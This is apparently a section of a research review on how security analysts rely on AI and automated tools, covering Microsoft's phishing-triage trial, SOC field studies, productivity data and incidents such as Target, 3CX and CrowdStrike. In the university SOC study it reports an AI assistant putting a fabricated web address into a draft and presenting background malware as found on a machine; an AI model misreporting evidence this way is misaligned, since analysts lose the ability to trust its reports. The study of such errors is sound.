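The 46 percent counts as over-reliance by the broad definition that Raees and Papangelis use. But it is automation bias only if the analysts gave the agent's benign verdicts more weight than the evidence warranted. They had good reason to give those verdicts a lot of weight, because they knew that 95 percent of them were right.

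Participants lost one point (C) for a false alarm and earned four (L) for catching an attack. The decision threshold, C / (C + L), was therefore 20 percent, and "malicious" was the better answer whenever the probability of phishing was higher than that.

Five of the 25 emails in each queue were phishing, so before looking at any evidence, an analyst without the agent is exactly at the threshold for answering "malicious". Even a slight sign of fraud justifies that answer.

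A benign verdict lowers the starting probability from 20 to 5 percent, which is odds of 1 to 19. The threshold of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. To get from one to the other, the analyst needs evidence that multiplies the odds by

(1/4) / (1/19) = 4.75

This multiplier is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the email is phishing than if it is harmless. Without the agent, any ratio above 1 is enough to call the email malicious. Suppose an email has an odd sender address that is three times as common in phishing as in harmless mail. An analyst in the control group should call it malicious. An analyst who has seen a benign verdict should call the same email harmless, and if it is the planted attack, she will miss it even though she reasoned correctly.

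The error rates in the trial show whether this kind of deference paid. For every 20 emails with a benign verdict, 19 of them harmless and one phishing, the expected scores are:

| Approach | Harmless emails judged correctly | Attacks caught | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge like the control group | 12.35 | 0.83 | 15.7 |
| Judge like the Aware group | 16.34 | 0.54 | 18.5 |
| Accept every benign verdict | 19 | 0 | 19.0 |

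The analysts who deferred to the agent scored better than those who judged independently, but they would have done slightly better by accepting every benign verdict without reading the emails. Accepting all five malicious verdicts would have earned 16 points, while the Aware group earned about 14.5 on those emails. Copying the agent over the whole queue would have scored 35, compared with about 33 for the Aware group and 29 for the control group, so by the trial's own scoring the analysts relied on the agent too little.

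Whether deference is beneficial depends on how much catching an attack is worth. Compared with the control group, the Aware group raised about four fewer false alarms in every 20 benign-labelled emails and missed 0.29 more attacks on average, so it avoided roughly 14 false alarms for each extra attack missed. Deference therefore stops being beneficial once catching an attack is worth more than about 14 correct answers on harmless emails, compared with the four it was worth in the trial.

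In a company, the value could easily be higher. If a false alarm wastes half an hour, 14 of them waste seven hours, which does far less damage than a serious intrusion but more than some minor ones. Whether the same behaviour is sensible or reckless could therefore depend on the organisation, and the trial can't show whether analysts would have looked harder if the stakes had been higher. Chowdhury and Tanvir point out that few experiments examine how analysts decide when one kind of error does more harm than the other.

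The calculation also assumes that analysts were trying to maximise points. Their pay depended on rank, and on speed as well as accuracy, which gave them another reason to accept a verdict instead of spending several minutes checking it.

### Less care or a higher standard of proof

Analysts who defer to the agent may still read the email as carefully as before but demand stronger evidence before contradicting the agent, or they may stop reading carefully. The second possibility is more worrying, because a careless reader would miss even a blatant attack.

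Signal detection theory offers a way to separate them. It describes a person's judgements with two numbers. One is sensitivity, written d′, which measures how well the person can tell phishing from harmless mail. The other is the cutoff, the strength of evidence at which the person starts to answer "malicious". Applied to the benign-labelled emails, the standard formulas give:

| | Sensitivity (d′) | Likelihood ratio at the cutoff | Best cutoff for points |
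|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 1.34 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Aware group | 1.18 | 1.8 | 4.75 |

The Aware group's sensitivity was only slightly lower, but its cutoff shifted considerably, so most of the extra misses seem to come from a higher standard of proof. Skipping alone fits the results less well. If the Aware analysts had accepted some benign verdicts unread and judged the rest as the control group did, they would have had to skip about 35 percent of them to reach a miss rate of 46 percent. Their false alarm rate would then have fallen from 35 percent to about 23 percent, but the actual rate was 14 percent.

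These estimates are rough because they treat each group as one average person, and the Aware group's sensitivity depends on a single planted attack per analyst. If the true miss rate were closer to 60 percent, skipping would explain the results almost as well. The agent's explanations may also have helped analysts recognise harmless emails, which would make their measured sensitivity higher than they would have achieved through their own reading.

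The cutoff moved in the right direction but not far enough to maximise points, and other experiments have found the same pattern. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people tried to detect signals with and without an automated diagnostic aid, and the researchers compared their results with an ideal strategy's. The paper's supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, sets out how far the cutoff should move after each cue from the aid. Participants used the aid too little, and fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

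People can also put in less effort when a machine helps them, even while trusting it too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked online participants to judge whether statements were true with the help of an AI's estimate. When the AI was confident, participants put in less effort, yet they would have been more accurate if they had followed it. They underused its estimates mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, not because they had a low opinion of the AI. Their reduced effort had only a small effect on accuracy. A similar, modest loss of care may have occurred in the phishing trial, where sensitivity was slightly lower.

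Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a definition of over-reliance that avoids some of this confusion. They look only at cases where the person and the AI would have given different answers, and measure how often the person follows the AI:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

A person over-relies if γ is higher than it would be for an ideal decision-maker with the same information, and under-relies if it is lower. Even an ideal decision-maker will sometimes follow a wrong verdict, so doing so is not in itself over-reliance. By this standard, and under the trial's scoring, the Aware group under-relied on benign verdicts. The trial did not collect analysts' answers before they saw the verdict, so γ cannot be calculated exactly.

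Guo and colleagues also separate the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely from the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. They reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Their losses came mainly from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. If that is true of security analysts, telling them to be more sceptical of every verdict would achieve little, because it would produce more false alarms as well as more catches. They would need help recognising the emails on which the agent is likely to fail.

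### Order, rarity and other doubts about the trial

Some of the extra misses may have come from the rarity of attacks rather than the agent's verdict. In the Aware group's queue, the five emails with malicious verdicts came first, followed by 20 emails that included only one attack. The control group saw attacks at a rate of 20 percent throughout. Even without automated advice, people tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones, a pattern researchers call the prevalence effect.

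*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) demonstrated this effect with email. Participants handled 300 email interactions in simulated clerical work, and 1, 5 or 20 percent of these were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1 percent of the mail, and accuracy fell at an increasing rate as attacks became rarer. Attacks made up 5 percent of the benign-labelled part of the Aware group's queue and 20 percent of the control group's queue, so queue order alone could have produced some of the gap between 46 and 17 percent.

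The Blind group's results would show whether the verdicts or the queue order caused the gap, because its members had the same order as the Aware group but no verdicts. If they missed about 17 percent of the planted attacks, the verdicts caused the gap, and if they missed nearly half, the order did. Bono says the trial would compare the Aware group with both other groups on this point, but the published table omits the Blind group.

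The planted errors differ from real ones. All the planted false negatives were phishing emails that the agent had recognised, so they contained signs of fraud that a machine could find. A real false negative is a phishing email that the agent failed to recognise, and people may well miss it too. The control group's 17 percent could therefore make independent review look more reliable than it is. Real errors might also come with specific but false reasons, which could be more persuasive than the generic ones in the trial, or easier to catch if an analyst checks them.

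Bono also removed 13 responses that scored below 40 percent: three from the Aware group, six from the Blind group and four from the control group. Dropping people because of their results can distort a randomised trial, although Bono reports that removing these responses made no qualitative difference.

The results also call for caution because Microsoft was testing its own product and uses such trials to sell its software. *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense*, a Microsoft brochure for its security agents, cites randomised trials as evidence of the agents' value, and the company's *The AI-powered CISO* quotes the Copilot results to security executives. The commercial interest shows more in what Microsoft emphasises than in the data. The abstract of the phishing paper reports that analysts did not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts, but doesn't mention that they missed far more of the attacks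 the agent had called harmless. Bono did publish that figure, and uses it to argue that analysts needn't review benign verdicts.

### Early errors and confident wording

The analysts in Microsoft's trial worked with the agent for less than an hour and received no feedback on their answers, so they had little chance to form habits. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) studied how reliance changes over a session. Participants in a simulated SOC worked through a sequence of alerts with an AI triage tool whose advice was sometimes misleading. The researchers logged their decisions and response times, and periodically asked them to explain their reasoning.

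Two patterns were common among participants. Some accepted more and more of the tool's recommendations, spent less time on each one and began to call their decisions obvious. Others met a misleading recommendation early and stayed sceptical for the rest of the session, checking and often overriding the tool even after it had become more accurate. Once participants settled into a pattern, they tended to keep to it. Large failures were more likely than gradual improvements to change their behaviour.

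Malamas and Koutras suggest that early experience can fix a person's trust at a level that hardly changes, at least within one session. This is a stronger claim than Lee and See's idea of inertia, in which trust lags behind performance, so two people who start with different opinions of a tool will end up with similar ones if they use it for long enough. Analysts in a SOC might therefore stay sceptical of a tool long after the vendor had fixed an early fault, or stop checking its output because it worked well at first.

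Participants were also more likely to accept recommendations in assertive language than hedged ones, and some mentioned the tool's tone as a reason. Assertive wording sometimes swayed even sceptical participants. A long run of high-confidence recommendations sped up the shift towards automatic acceptance, while more varied confidence slowed it. In Tariq and colleagues' experiment with non-experts, people also followed confidently worded verdicts more often, including wrong ones.

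It is hard to know how reliable these findings are. The paper reports no sample size or statistical tests, and not all the participants were professional analysts. The described design is also hard to reconcile with the main result. Malamas and Koutras write that every participant saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same behaviour from the tool, but they compare people who met an early error with people whose early recommendations were correct. If everyone saw the same sequence, the two groups must differ in whether they noticed the error. People who notice errors early may be more careful, and would then have continued to override the tool whatever its early record.

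A small study by Rajhans (2026), *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, also found that the way advice is presented affects whether people accept it. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, with the AI's recommendations explained in four different styles. They were right 71 percent of the time with a short written rationale and 82 percent with a confidence bar that expanded into a fuller explanation. Novices sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically, while several practitioners hesitated to trust them. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, doesn't report separate results for wrong recommendations, so the size of this effect is unknown. Rajhans also treats a higher score on a trust questionnaire as better calibration, but more trust is an improvement only if the tool deserves it.

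Microsoft's existing data could provide a better test of the effect of early errors. Every analyst in the Aware group saw a harmless email wrongly labelled malicious among the first five emails and a planted attack wrongly labelled benign among the remaining 20, both in random positions. If trust grows stronger with use, analysts who saw the attack near the end of the queue should have missed it more often than those who saw it soon after the first five emails. If an early error makes people sceptical, analysts who saw the false positive first should have caught the attack more often than those who saw it fifth. With 56 analysts, only a large effect would be detectable. The analysts also never learned which verdicts were wrong, so an early error could affect only those who spotted it.

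## Logs, fieldwork and incidents from working security teams

The analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial used the agent for less than an hour, on emails that somebody else had chosen. At work, analysts decide for themselves when to use a tool and may use it for months. Researchers have studied this everyday use by reading chat logs, joining security teams as analysts and comparing companies' performance data. In these studies, hardly anybody knows which of the tool's answers were wrong. Investigators of major incidents know more about what went wrong, but they look only at cases that ended badly.

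### What 45 analysts asked GPT-4

eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks, let its analysts use GPT-4 from May 2023. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed the 3,090 usable queries that 45 analysts sent over ten months. They worked in SOCs in Ireland and Canada, according to CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), a news release from the Australian science agency behind the analysis. The analysts could use the model as they liked during live investigations. However, it had no connection to the internet or to the company's security systems, and eSentire told them not to give it sensitive data.

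About 31 percent of the queries were about commands. Typically, an analyst had found a line of instructions in a log and wanted to know what it did. Another 22 percent asked for help with text, such as rewording the description of an incident, and 11 percent were about scripts and other code. Only about 4 percent asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Of the 950 queries about commands, 3 percent asked for a verdict, and all of those came from seven analysts.

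Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts wanted evidence and preferred to make the decision themselves. That may be right, but the figure may also be low because GPT-4 had no access to the alert, the user's history or the rest of the network. It was therefore poorly placed to give a verdict, and the analysts presumably knew this.

The model could also give a verdict that nobody had asked for. Its explanations of commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour, and many also described risks and recommended next steps. If an analyst asks what a command does and reads that it is trying to log in without a password, she has almost been told that it is malicious, although the study counts her query as a request for an explanation. CSIRO describes the tasks as mostly routine and low-risk, but interpreting a command, though routine, isn't low-risk if it determines how an analyst handles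 an alert. If the model wrongly describes a malicious command as ordinary maintenance, an analyst who only asked what the command does may dismiss a real attack.

A few people sent most of the queries:

| Analysts | Queries | Share of all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Most active analyst | 629 | 20% |
| Next 10 | 1,902 | 62% |
| Remaining 34 | 559 | 18% |

The last group averaged about 16 queries each in ten months, so the log mainly reflects the habits of 11 people. The ranking of the most common tasks stayed the same when the researchers left out the heaviest users, but they didn't run that check on the share of queries in which users asked for a verdict.

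The chat log can't show whether analysts checked an answer unless they asked the model a follow-up question. After reading an explanation of a command, an analyst might look the command up in a manual, run it on an isolated machine, ask a colleague or simply believe the explanation, and the log would look the same in each case. By the study's counts, about 1,280 queries (41 percent) were not part of any longer exchange. In those cases, the analyst may have accepted the answer, checked it elsewhere or found it useless.

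Singh and colleagues didn't assess whether the model's answers were correct, and for privacy reasons they couldn't interview the analysts. They did find that one analyst stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, and another stopped after it refused a request. Two others kept using it for months after apparent errors. These cases probably include only errors that someone noticed, because an analyst who believed a wrong answer would have had no reason to react.

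The GPT-4 version in the study dates from June 2023 and worked only with what analysts typed or pasted in. Newer assistants can read an alert, search the logs and write a report with a verdict before the analyst asks a question. The 4 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how people respond to verdicts they didn't ask for.

### An assistant that drafts the verdict

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant of the newer kind in the SOC of a large university. Two doctoral students worked there as analysts during 14 months of fieldwork and built the assistant, called the Companion, around the team's existing routine. When an analyst gave it a ticket (the team's record of an alert), it searched the logs, looked up suspicious addresses, identified the device and its owner, and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It had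 read-only access, so it couldn't close a ticket, block traffic or disable an account. The analysts delegated evidence collection and the first draft but kept the final decision.

The researchers compared the Companion's drafts with the reports that analysts filed on 108 tickets between late April and July 2026. Six analysts used the Companion, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets. The SOC's managers allowed only more experienced staff to use it, and those analysts chose which tickets to give it.

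Analysts reused at least some of the draft's text on 91 percent of tickets. They kept its verdict on 67 percent and its recommendation on 69 percent. Those averages conceal a large difference between benign verdicts and the rest, which becomes clear when the study's counts are laid out by verdict:

| Companion's draft verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
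| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts accepted every benign verdict but changed 36 of the other 70. They made 34 of those 36 less serious.

For a similar reason, the 69 percent figure for recommendations makes the analysts look much more willing to act on the Companion's advice than they were. Drafts that labeled a ticket benign recommended no action, so the analysts had nothing to reject. They dropped the recommended action on 34 of the other 70 tickets, though in two of those cases somebody had already taken it.

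The analysts often had a good reason for changing a verdict. Of the 26 uncertain verdicts that they changed to benign, 15 came from a single detection rule. It flagged a Cloudflare service that creates a "tunnel", which lets people reach a machine on a private network from outside. The analysts knew that students at the university often set up such tunnels, but the Companion didn't have this information. Such local knowledge is one of the best arguments for having a human reviewer. But knowing that students often use tunnels doesn't establish who set up a particular one. A typical alert included a warning that attackers use the service too. An analyst who closed all such alerts because students use tunnels would also close any caused by an attacker.

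Nobody knows whether the 38 benign verdicts were correct, because the study had no independent review of the tickets. If 5 percent of the Companion's benign verdicts were wrong, as in Microsoft's trial, a set of 38 would contain about two missed attacks on average, with a 14 percent chance of containing none. The analysts' complete agreement could mean that the Companion missed no attacks in these tickets, or that the analysts didn't catch its errors. The second possibility is realistic, given the deference Bono measured by planting wrong benign verdicts.

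### What the university analysts checked

At first the Companion reported its lookup results as text. The analysts were unwilling to accept these results, even when they were correct, and one insisted on repeating the queries by hand. They gave it only three tickets in the first four weeks. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of the page behind each lookup, and the analysts submitted the other 105 tickets after that change. The language model could produce only text, so analysts could be confident that it hadn't invented the screenshots.

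Three tickets are too few for a before-and-after comparison, and the Companion changed in other ways during the study. Still, the analysts clearly wanted the screenshots, since they included at least some of them in 95 of the 105 later reports. On 51 tickets they also added a screenshot that the Companion hadn't taken. This is some of the best evidence of checking in the study, because it suggests they had looked something up for themselves.

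A screenshot confirms what a lookup returned, but not that the result is relevant. One alert linked to a page about a known piece of malware, only as background. The Companion looked up the malware and reported it as though it had been found on the university's computer. A screenshot of that lookup would have been genuine. The analyst rejected the verdict and closed the ticket as benign.

In another draft, the Companion named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any of its lookups. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts remained vigilant. It was the only fabricated evidence they identified in the 108 tickets. The catch is encouraging, but a single case can't establish a detection rate.

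Both errors made an event look more dangerous than it was, and both put something in the draft that an analyst could question. If the Companion had failed to search the log with an attacker's traces, the draft might have looked complete. Analysts seldom asked it to look further, and they sent it follow-up messages on only 17 tickets.

The researchers also argue that analysts became more comfortable trusting the Companion as they shaped its behaviour. When analysts rewrote its standing instructions, the median similarity between the draft and the final report was 98 percent, compared with 70 percent under the original instructions. This is weak evidence of greater trust. A draft in an analyst's preferred layout needs less editing whatever she thinks of its reasoning, and the analysts who wrote their own instructions may already have been the most enthusiastic users.

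### Tools that a company's analysts tested and adopted

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of fieldwork in a multinational company's security operations centre (SOC). Two doctoral researchers worked with 18 participants, including analysts, managers and members of neighbouring teams. They built three tools that ran on the company's own infrastructure. One wrote log search queries, and another drafted explanations of what had caused incidents. The third looked for computers that had stopped reporting to the security system and drafted emails to their owners.

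The first version of the query tool disrupted the analysts' work and drew complaints. It couldn't take in the details of a particular alert, so it filled its queries with generic or invented values. Such errors can be dangerous because a query with an invented username may run without an error message and find nothing, which looks the same as an absence of suspicious activity. Analysts used the tool more after the researchers added a separate box for logs and examples from the team's own investigations.

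Hahn and colleagues report that analysts moved from early scepticism to sustained use of the tools, but still treated the output as provisional. The analysts considered whether they could inspect a result quickly, whether similar inputs gave similar answers, and whether checking took more effort than the tool saved. These are sensible conditions for adopting a tool, but not all of them test its accuracy. A tool that makes the same mistake every time would still be consistent. The paper also doesn't count how many errors the analysts caught or missed, so it describes their careful checking without measuring how well it worked.

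The tool for finding silent computers would have saved much more time if the language model could query internal systems without a person's involvement. The researchers proposed safeguards and discussed them with the AI governance team, but that team never approved the access, so analysts kept supplying the data by hand. In this SOC, the governance team limited the model's autonomy, regardless of what individual analysts thought of the tool.

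*Non-Disruptive Disruption*, a workshop paper by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues on the same fieldwork, explains that everyone in the company's team worked remotely. The researchers observed them through video meetings, shared screens and messages, so they could easily have missed what an analyst did alone with a draft, including accepting it without much thought. As in the university study, the researchers were also assessing tools they had built themselves, with people whose cooperation they depended on.

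A new recruit regularly began investigations with the tool that analyses causes, to find an approach. This order of work is the reverse of independent review. It may well help a beginner who would otherwise be stuck, but a beginner is also less likely to notice if the tool has started the investigation in the wrong place.

### Faster work in live operations

Estimates of time saved are hard to interpret, because the saving may be smaller than people think and may come partly from checking less. At the university, the three main users thought the Companion saved them a good deal of time, and Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30 to 50 percent. But the researchers relied on the analysts' estimates and had no timed records of tickets handled without the Companion. The novices in Microsoft's Copilot trial greatly overestimated how much time they saved.

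Microsoft has better data on how long incidents take to resolve, drawn from its customers' live operations. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that adopted Copilot with 88 that did not. In the third month after adoption, the average time to resolve an incident was about 30 percent lower than the comparison would predict. It did not change significantly in the first two months.

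*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, looked at other measures. Adoption was associated with 23 percent fewer alerts per incident and a 68 percent lower probability that a team would reopen a closed incident. The reopening result depended heavily on how the researchers filtered the data. Without filtering, the reduction was 19 percent and not statistically significant.

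Both papers acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect. The organisations chose whether to adopt Copilot, and a company that buys a new AI tool may also be hiring analysts or improving its detection rules. Comparing adopters with non-adopters removes the effect of trends that affect everybody, but not of changes that happen mainly at the adopters.

Even randomising these studies would not isolate reliance. Suppose an analyst spends an hour on each incident, including 20 minutes checking the evidence. If she stops checking, she will take 33 percent less time, which is close to the improvement Microsoft measured. But she could save the same 20 minutes by checking just as carefully with better information, so researchers could not tell from the average resolution time whether she had stopped checking.

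The number of reopened incidents seems closer to a measure of mistakes, but a team reopens an incident only if it finds a reason to. If an analyst wrongly closes a real attack and nobody notices, the case counts as a success. If analysts relied more on benign verdicts and looked into fewer closed cases, reopenings could fall while missed attacks rose.

### What failures can and can't show

After a serious failure, investigators often find out what was happening on the network. This makes incidents useful for understanding how people respond to correct and incorrect warnings, but not for estimating how often they respond badly. Suppose a company ignores 1,000 urgent alerts in a year. 999 are false, and the other warns of an attack that leads to a breach. An investigation will find that staff ignored a genuine warning. Nobody will investigate the 999 times when ignoring an alert did no harm,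 or publish a report about an analyst who caught a tool's mistake in time.

Incidents also give a distorted picture of which errors are common. Investigators can find an ignored alert in the records and ask why nobody acted on it, but an attack that a tool did not detect leaves no alert to find. Public accounts may therefore make ignored warnings look more important than the mistake of assuming that no alert means no attack, even if that mistake is just as common.

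The three cases below involve conventional security software, not AI assistants that investigate and explain. The university SOC case is closer to today's AI defenders, and its errors are documented in unusual detail, but analysts caught them before they caused any reported harm.

### Target, 2013

In late 2013, attackers stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, along with personal information about as many as 70 million customers. They had first got into its network with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the committee's majority staff, gives this sequence:

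| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 28 November | Symantec's antivirus software detects malicious behaviour involving a Target server |
| 30 November | Attackers install malware for moving stolen data out, and FireEye's detection system raises urgent alerts about the same server |
| 2 December | Stolen data starts to leave the network |
| Around midnight, 2–3 December | Attackers update the malware twice, causing more urgent alerts |
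| 12 December | The Justice Department contacts Target, whose officials say they had been unaware of the breach |

Target's security team reportedly neither reacted to the FireEye alerts nor allowed the software to delete the malware automatically. If the alerts went out when the malware arrived, the team had about two days to act before any data left Target's network.

This was under-reliance, but the staff may not have simply overlooked the alerts. Target said in March 2014 that its team had evaluated the activity and decided it didn't require immediate follow-up. If so, they considered the warning and misjudged it. Two products had implicated the same server, which should have been considerably stronger evidence of an attack than a single alert. But it is hard to say how unreasonable the decision was without knowing how many other urgent alerts the team received that week.

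The staff report appeared before Target had finished its forensic examination, and it drew on press coverage, including *Bloomberg Businessweek* for its account of the FireEye alerts. It is therefore better evidence for the general sequence of events than for what particular analysts were thinking.

Disallowing automatic deletion is a common precaution against removing the wrong file, though the decision looks bad in hindsight. As with Microsoft's semi-automation, the drawback is that real malware stays in place until somebody responds.

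### 3CX, 2023

3CX makes telephone software for businesses. In March 2023, attackers hid malicious code in its desktop app, and the company unknowingly sent it to customers as a normal, digitally signed update. SentinelOne's security software began flagging the app on 22 March. Customers asked about the alarms on 3CX's support forum, and for about a week many people, including some at 3CX, took them for false alarms. On 29 March, the security company CrowdStrike publicly reported malicious activity from the app. 3CX confirmed the problem the next day and told customers to uninstall it. Mandiant, which investigated for 3CX, later traced the intrusion to an employee who had installed trading software that attackers had also tampered with.

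The customers had reasonable grounds to doubt the alarm. The app came from a supplier they knew, through the usual channel and with a valid signature, and new versions of harmless programs sometimes set off security software. Many customers were also seeing the same alarm at once, which would be expected whether the detector had misjudged a single file or the supplier had sent malware to everybody.

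The number of alarms was therefore poor evidence either way, because many customers reporting the same detection of the same file are not giving independent warnings. Examining what the app did, such as which servers it contacted and what it downloaded, would have provided better evidence. That work takes time and skill, and most companies that buy telephone software would reasonably expect the supplier to do it.

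Administrators often respond to a supposed false alarm by telling the security software to ignore the program in future. If the alarm was real, this can make things worse by suppressing later alerts too. Anyone who did this with the 3CX app would have stopped receiving warnings about a real attack.

### CrowdStrike, 2024

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty security software update that crashed Windows machines worldwide. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines were stuck in a cycle of crashes and needed repair by hand.

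According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, the update was a small file of detection data, which the software on each machine used to recognise suspicious behaviour. The file used a new type of detection that was defined with 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20. The July file was the first to depend on the 21st field, so the software tried to read a value that wasn't there and crashed Windows.

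The file installed itself that morning, so no customer made a bad decision about whether to follow advice. But before the release, the program CrowdStrike used to validate such files had wrongly passed this one. In its preliminary review, the company wrote that it had released the file partly because it trusted the validator's checks and because earlier files of the same type had worked. That good record had made the validator's approval seem sufficient, much as an analyst may leave closed alerts unread after a long run of correct verdicts.

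Some customers thought they had protected themselves against a bad update by staying one or two versions behind. That setting applied to the main software but not to the detection data files, which went to everyone at once. A change to those files crashed the customers' machines.

People can cite Target to argue for automatic action and CrowdStrike to argue against it. The two cases show the harm each policy can do, but a company choosing between them also needs to know how often its software is wrong and how quickly its staff respond. It can also install updates in stages instead of approving each one or accepting them all at once. CrowdStrike has since started releasing detection files in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them. If it had sent the July file to 1 percent of the affected machines first and stopped when they crashed, the failure would have reached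 about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

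## Surveys and interviews about following security advice

Logs and incident records show what people did with security software but rarely why, so researchers also ask people directly. For many years they have asked employees about company rules, and more recently they have asked security analysts how much of their work they would let a machine do.

### Why employees obey security rules

Researchers now have enough surveys of policy compliance to pool their results in meta-analyses. In *Seeing the forest and the trees*, Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy pooled 25 quantitative studies, partly because the studies' findings were inconsistent. Together, the studies had used 105 different variables to try to explain compliance, and the researchers sorted these variables into 17 categories.

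*Reliable Behavioural Factors in the Information Security* gives effect sizes. It covers 14 factors from several theories, and finds that 11 are reliably associated with secure behaviour. It sorts them by the minimum size that the effect reliably reaches:

| Minimum effect | Factors |
|---|---|
| 0.3 (medium) | Attitude; perceived usefulness |
| 0.1 (weak) | What other people expect; severity of the threat; confidence in one's own ability; sense of control; effectiveness of the precaution; its cost; its ease of use; certainty of punishment; severity of punishment |

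If these figures are read as correlations, an effect of 0.3 accounts for 9 percent of the differences between people and an effect of 0.1 for 1 percent. The figures are minimums, so the true effects may be larger. Still, employees' opinion of a precaution seems to predict their behaviour better than their fear of punishment does. This doesn't prove that changing opinions would change behaviour, because people who already follow a rule may come to approve of it.

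Four of the five beliefs in protection motivation theory are among the 11 factors. The missing one is vulnerability, the belief that an attack could happen to oneself. One possible reason is that feeling vulnerable may lead people to take precautions, which may then make them feel safer. In a survey that questions people only once, these two effects could cancel out.

### From intention to behaviour

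Many studies of compliance measure what employees intend to do, because asking them is much easier than watching them. Research on security training suggests that this can be misleading. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) pooled 69 training studies and compared the effects on behaviour with the effects on its supposed predictors, such as attitudes and knowledge.

| Outcome | Effect of training (d) | 95% confidence interval |
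|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, knowledge and other predictors | 1.02 | 0.58 to 1.46 |
| Behaviour | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.80 |

The measure d is the difference between two averages, divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person scores higher than about 85 percent of untrained people when d is 1.02, and higher than about 64 percent when d is 0.36.

Prümmer and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that current training is clearly unable to change behaviour. The interval for behaviour includes zero but also extends to 0.80, which would be a large effect. The gap between the two outcomes is slightly better supported. If the two estimates come from independent sets of studies, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4 percent of the time.

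Some of the gap between attitude and behaviour arises because two fairly strong correlations can combine into a weak one. Suppose attitude has a correlation of 0.5 with intention, intention has a correlation of 0.5 with behaviour, and attitude affects behaviour only through intention. The correlation between attitude and behaviour is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in behaviour. Questionnaires can also exaggerate the correlation between attitude and intention, because someone who wants to appear conscientious will give the approved answer about both.

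Circumstances also affect whether people do what they say they will. An employee answering a questionnaire is thinking only about security, but she may be trying to pay an invoice when a phishing email arrives. She also can't act on an intention unless she notices the occasion for it, so she may sincerely intend to report every phishing email and still fail to report the one that fools her. Similarly, an analyst who sincerely intends to reject every wrong verdict can reject only those she recognizes as wrong.

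### What experts recommend and what they do

Security experts don't always follow their own advice. Ortloff, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Replication*, repeated a survey from ten years earlier that had compared experts with ordinary users. They questioned 990 American non-experts and 75 experts, most of them European, and interviewed another 35 experts at security events. The two groups differed noticeably on email:

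| Advice | Experts who call it good | Non-experts who call it effective | Experts who say they follow it | Non-experts who say they follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't open attachments from unknown senders | 80% | 94% | 11% | 56% |
| Don't click on links from unknown senders | 61% | 92% | 65% | 82% |
| Don't enter passwords on sites linked from emails | 77% | 93% | 60% | 77% |

By these answers, the experts are the less compliant group. Ortloff and colleagues suggest that experts have the knowledge or confidence to ignore rules they consider unnecessary. For example, someone who knows how to open an attachment in isolation doesn't need a blanket ban on opening them. But people can be confident without knowing enough, and the survey didn't record who came to harm, so it can't show whether the experts were making sensible exceptions or taking avoidable risks.

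The survey also asked about getting security advice from AI, such as ChatGPT. 25 percent of experts called this good advice for a non-technical person, and 49 percent gave it one of the two lowest ratings. Among non-experts, 27 percent thought it would be effective and 31 percent said they were likely to do it. Of the 27 pieces of advice in the survey, only two got lower average ratings from non-experts, and both were about storing passwords carelessly.

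People who are wary of AI may still over-rely on it. The question was about consulting a chatbot in general, in 2024, not about how people treat a specific answer. Even people who distrusted the sabotaged chatbot sometimes followed its advice.

Many of the experts interviewed thought ordinary users shouldn't have to make these decisions at all. They favoured automatic updates and built-in protection, although some wanted users to keep a degree of control.

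### Analysts who would rather not share

Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 security analysts about whether humans or automation should handle tasks at two stages of responding to an incident. The analysts favoured either entirely human or fully automated handling, and had little desire for anything in between.

Many analysts would apparently prefer to do the whole job or none of it. This is awkward for companies that sell AI defenders, and for anyone who hopes to supervise these systems, because usually the software investigates and a person approves or corrects the result.

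The finding could mean that some analysts want people in charge and others want machines, or that the same analysts want machines for some tasks and people for others. A manager could divide up the tasks if preferences depend on the task, but would have to disappoint somebody if the analysts disagree with each other.

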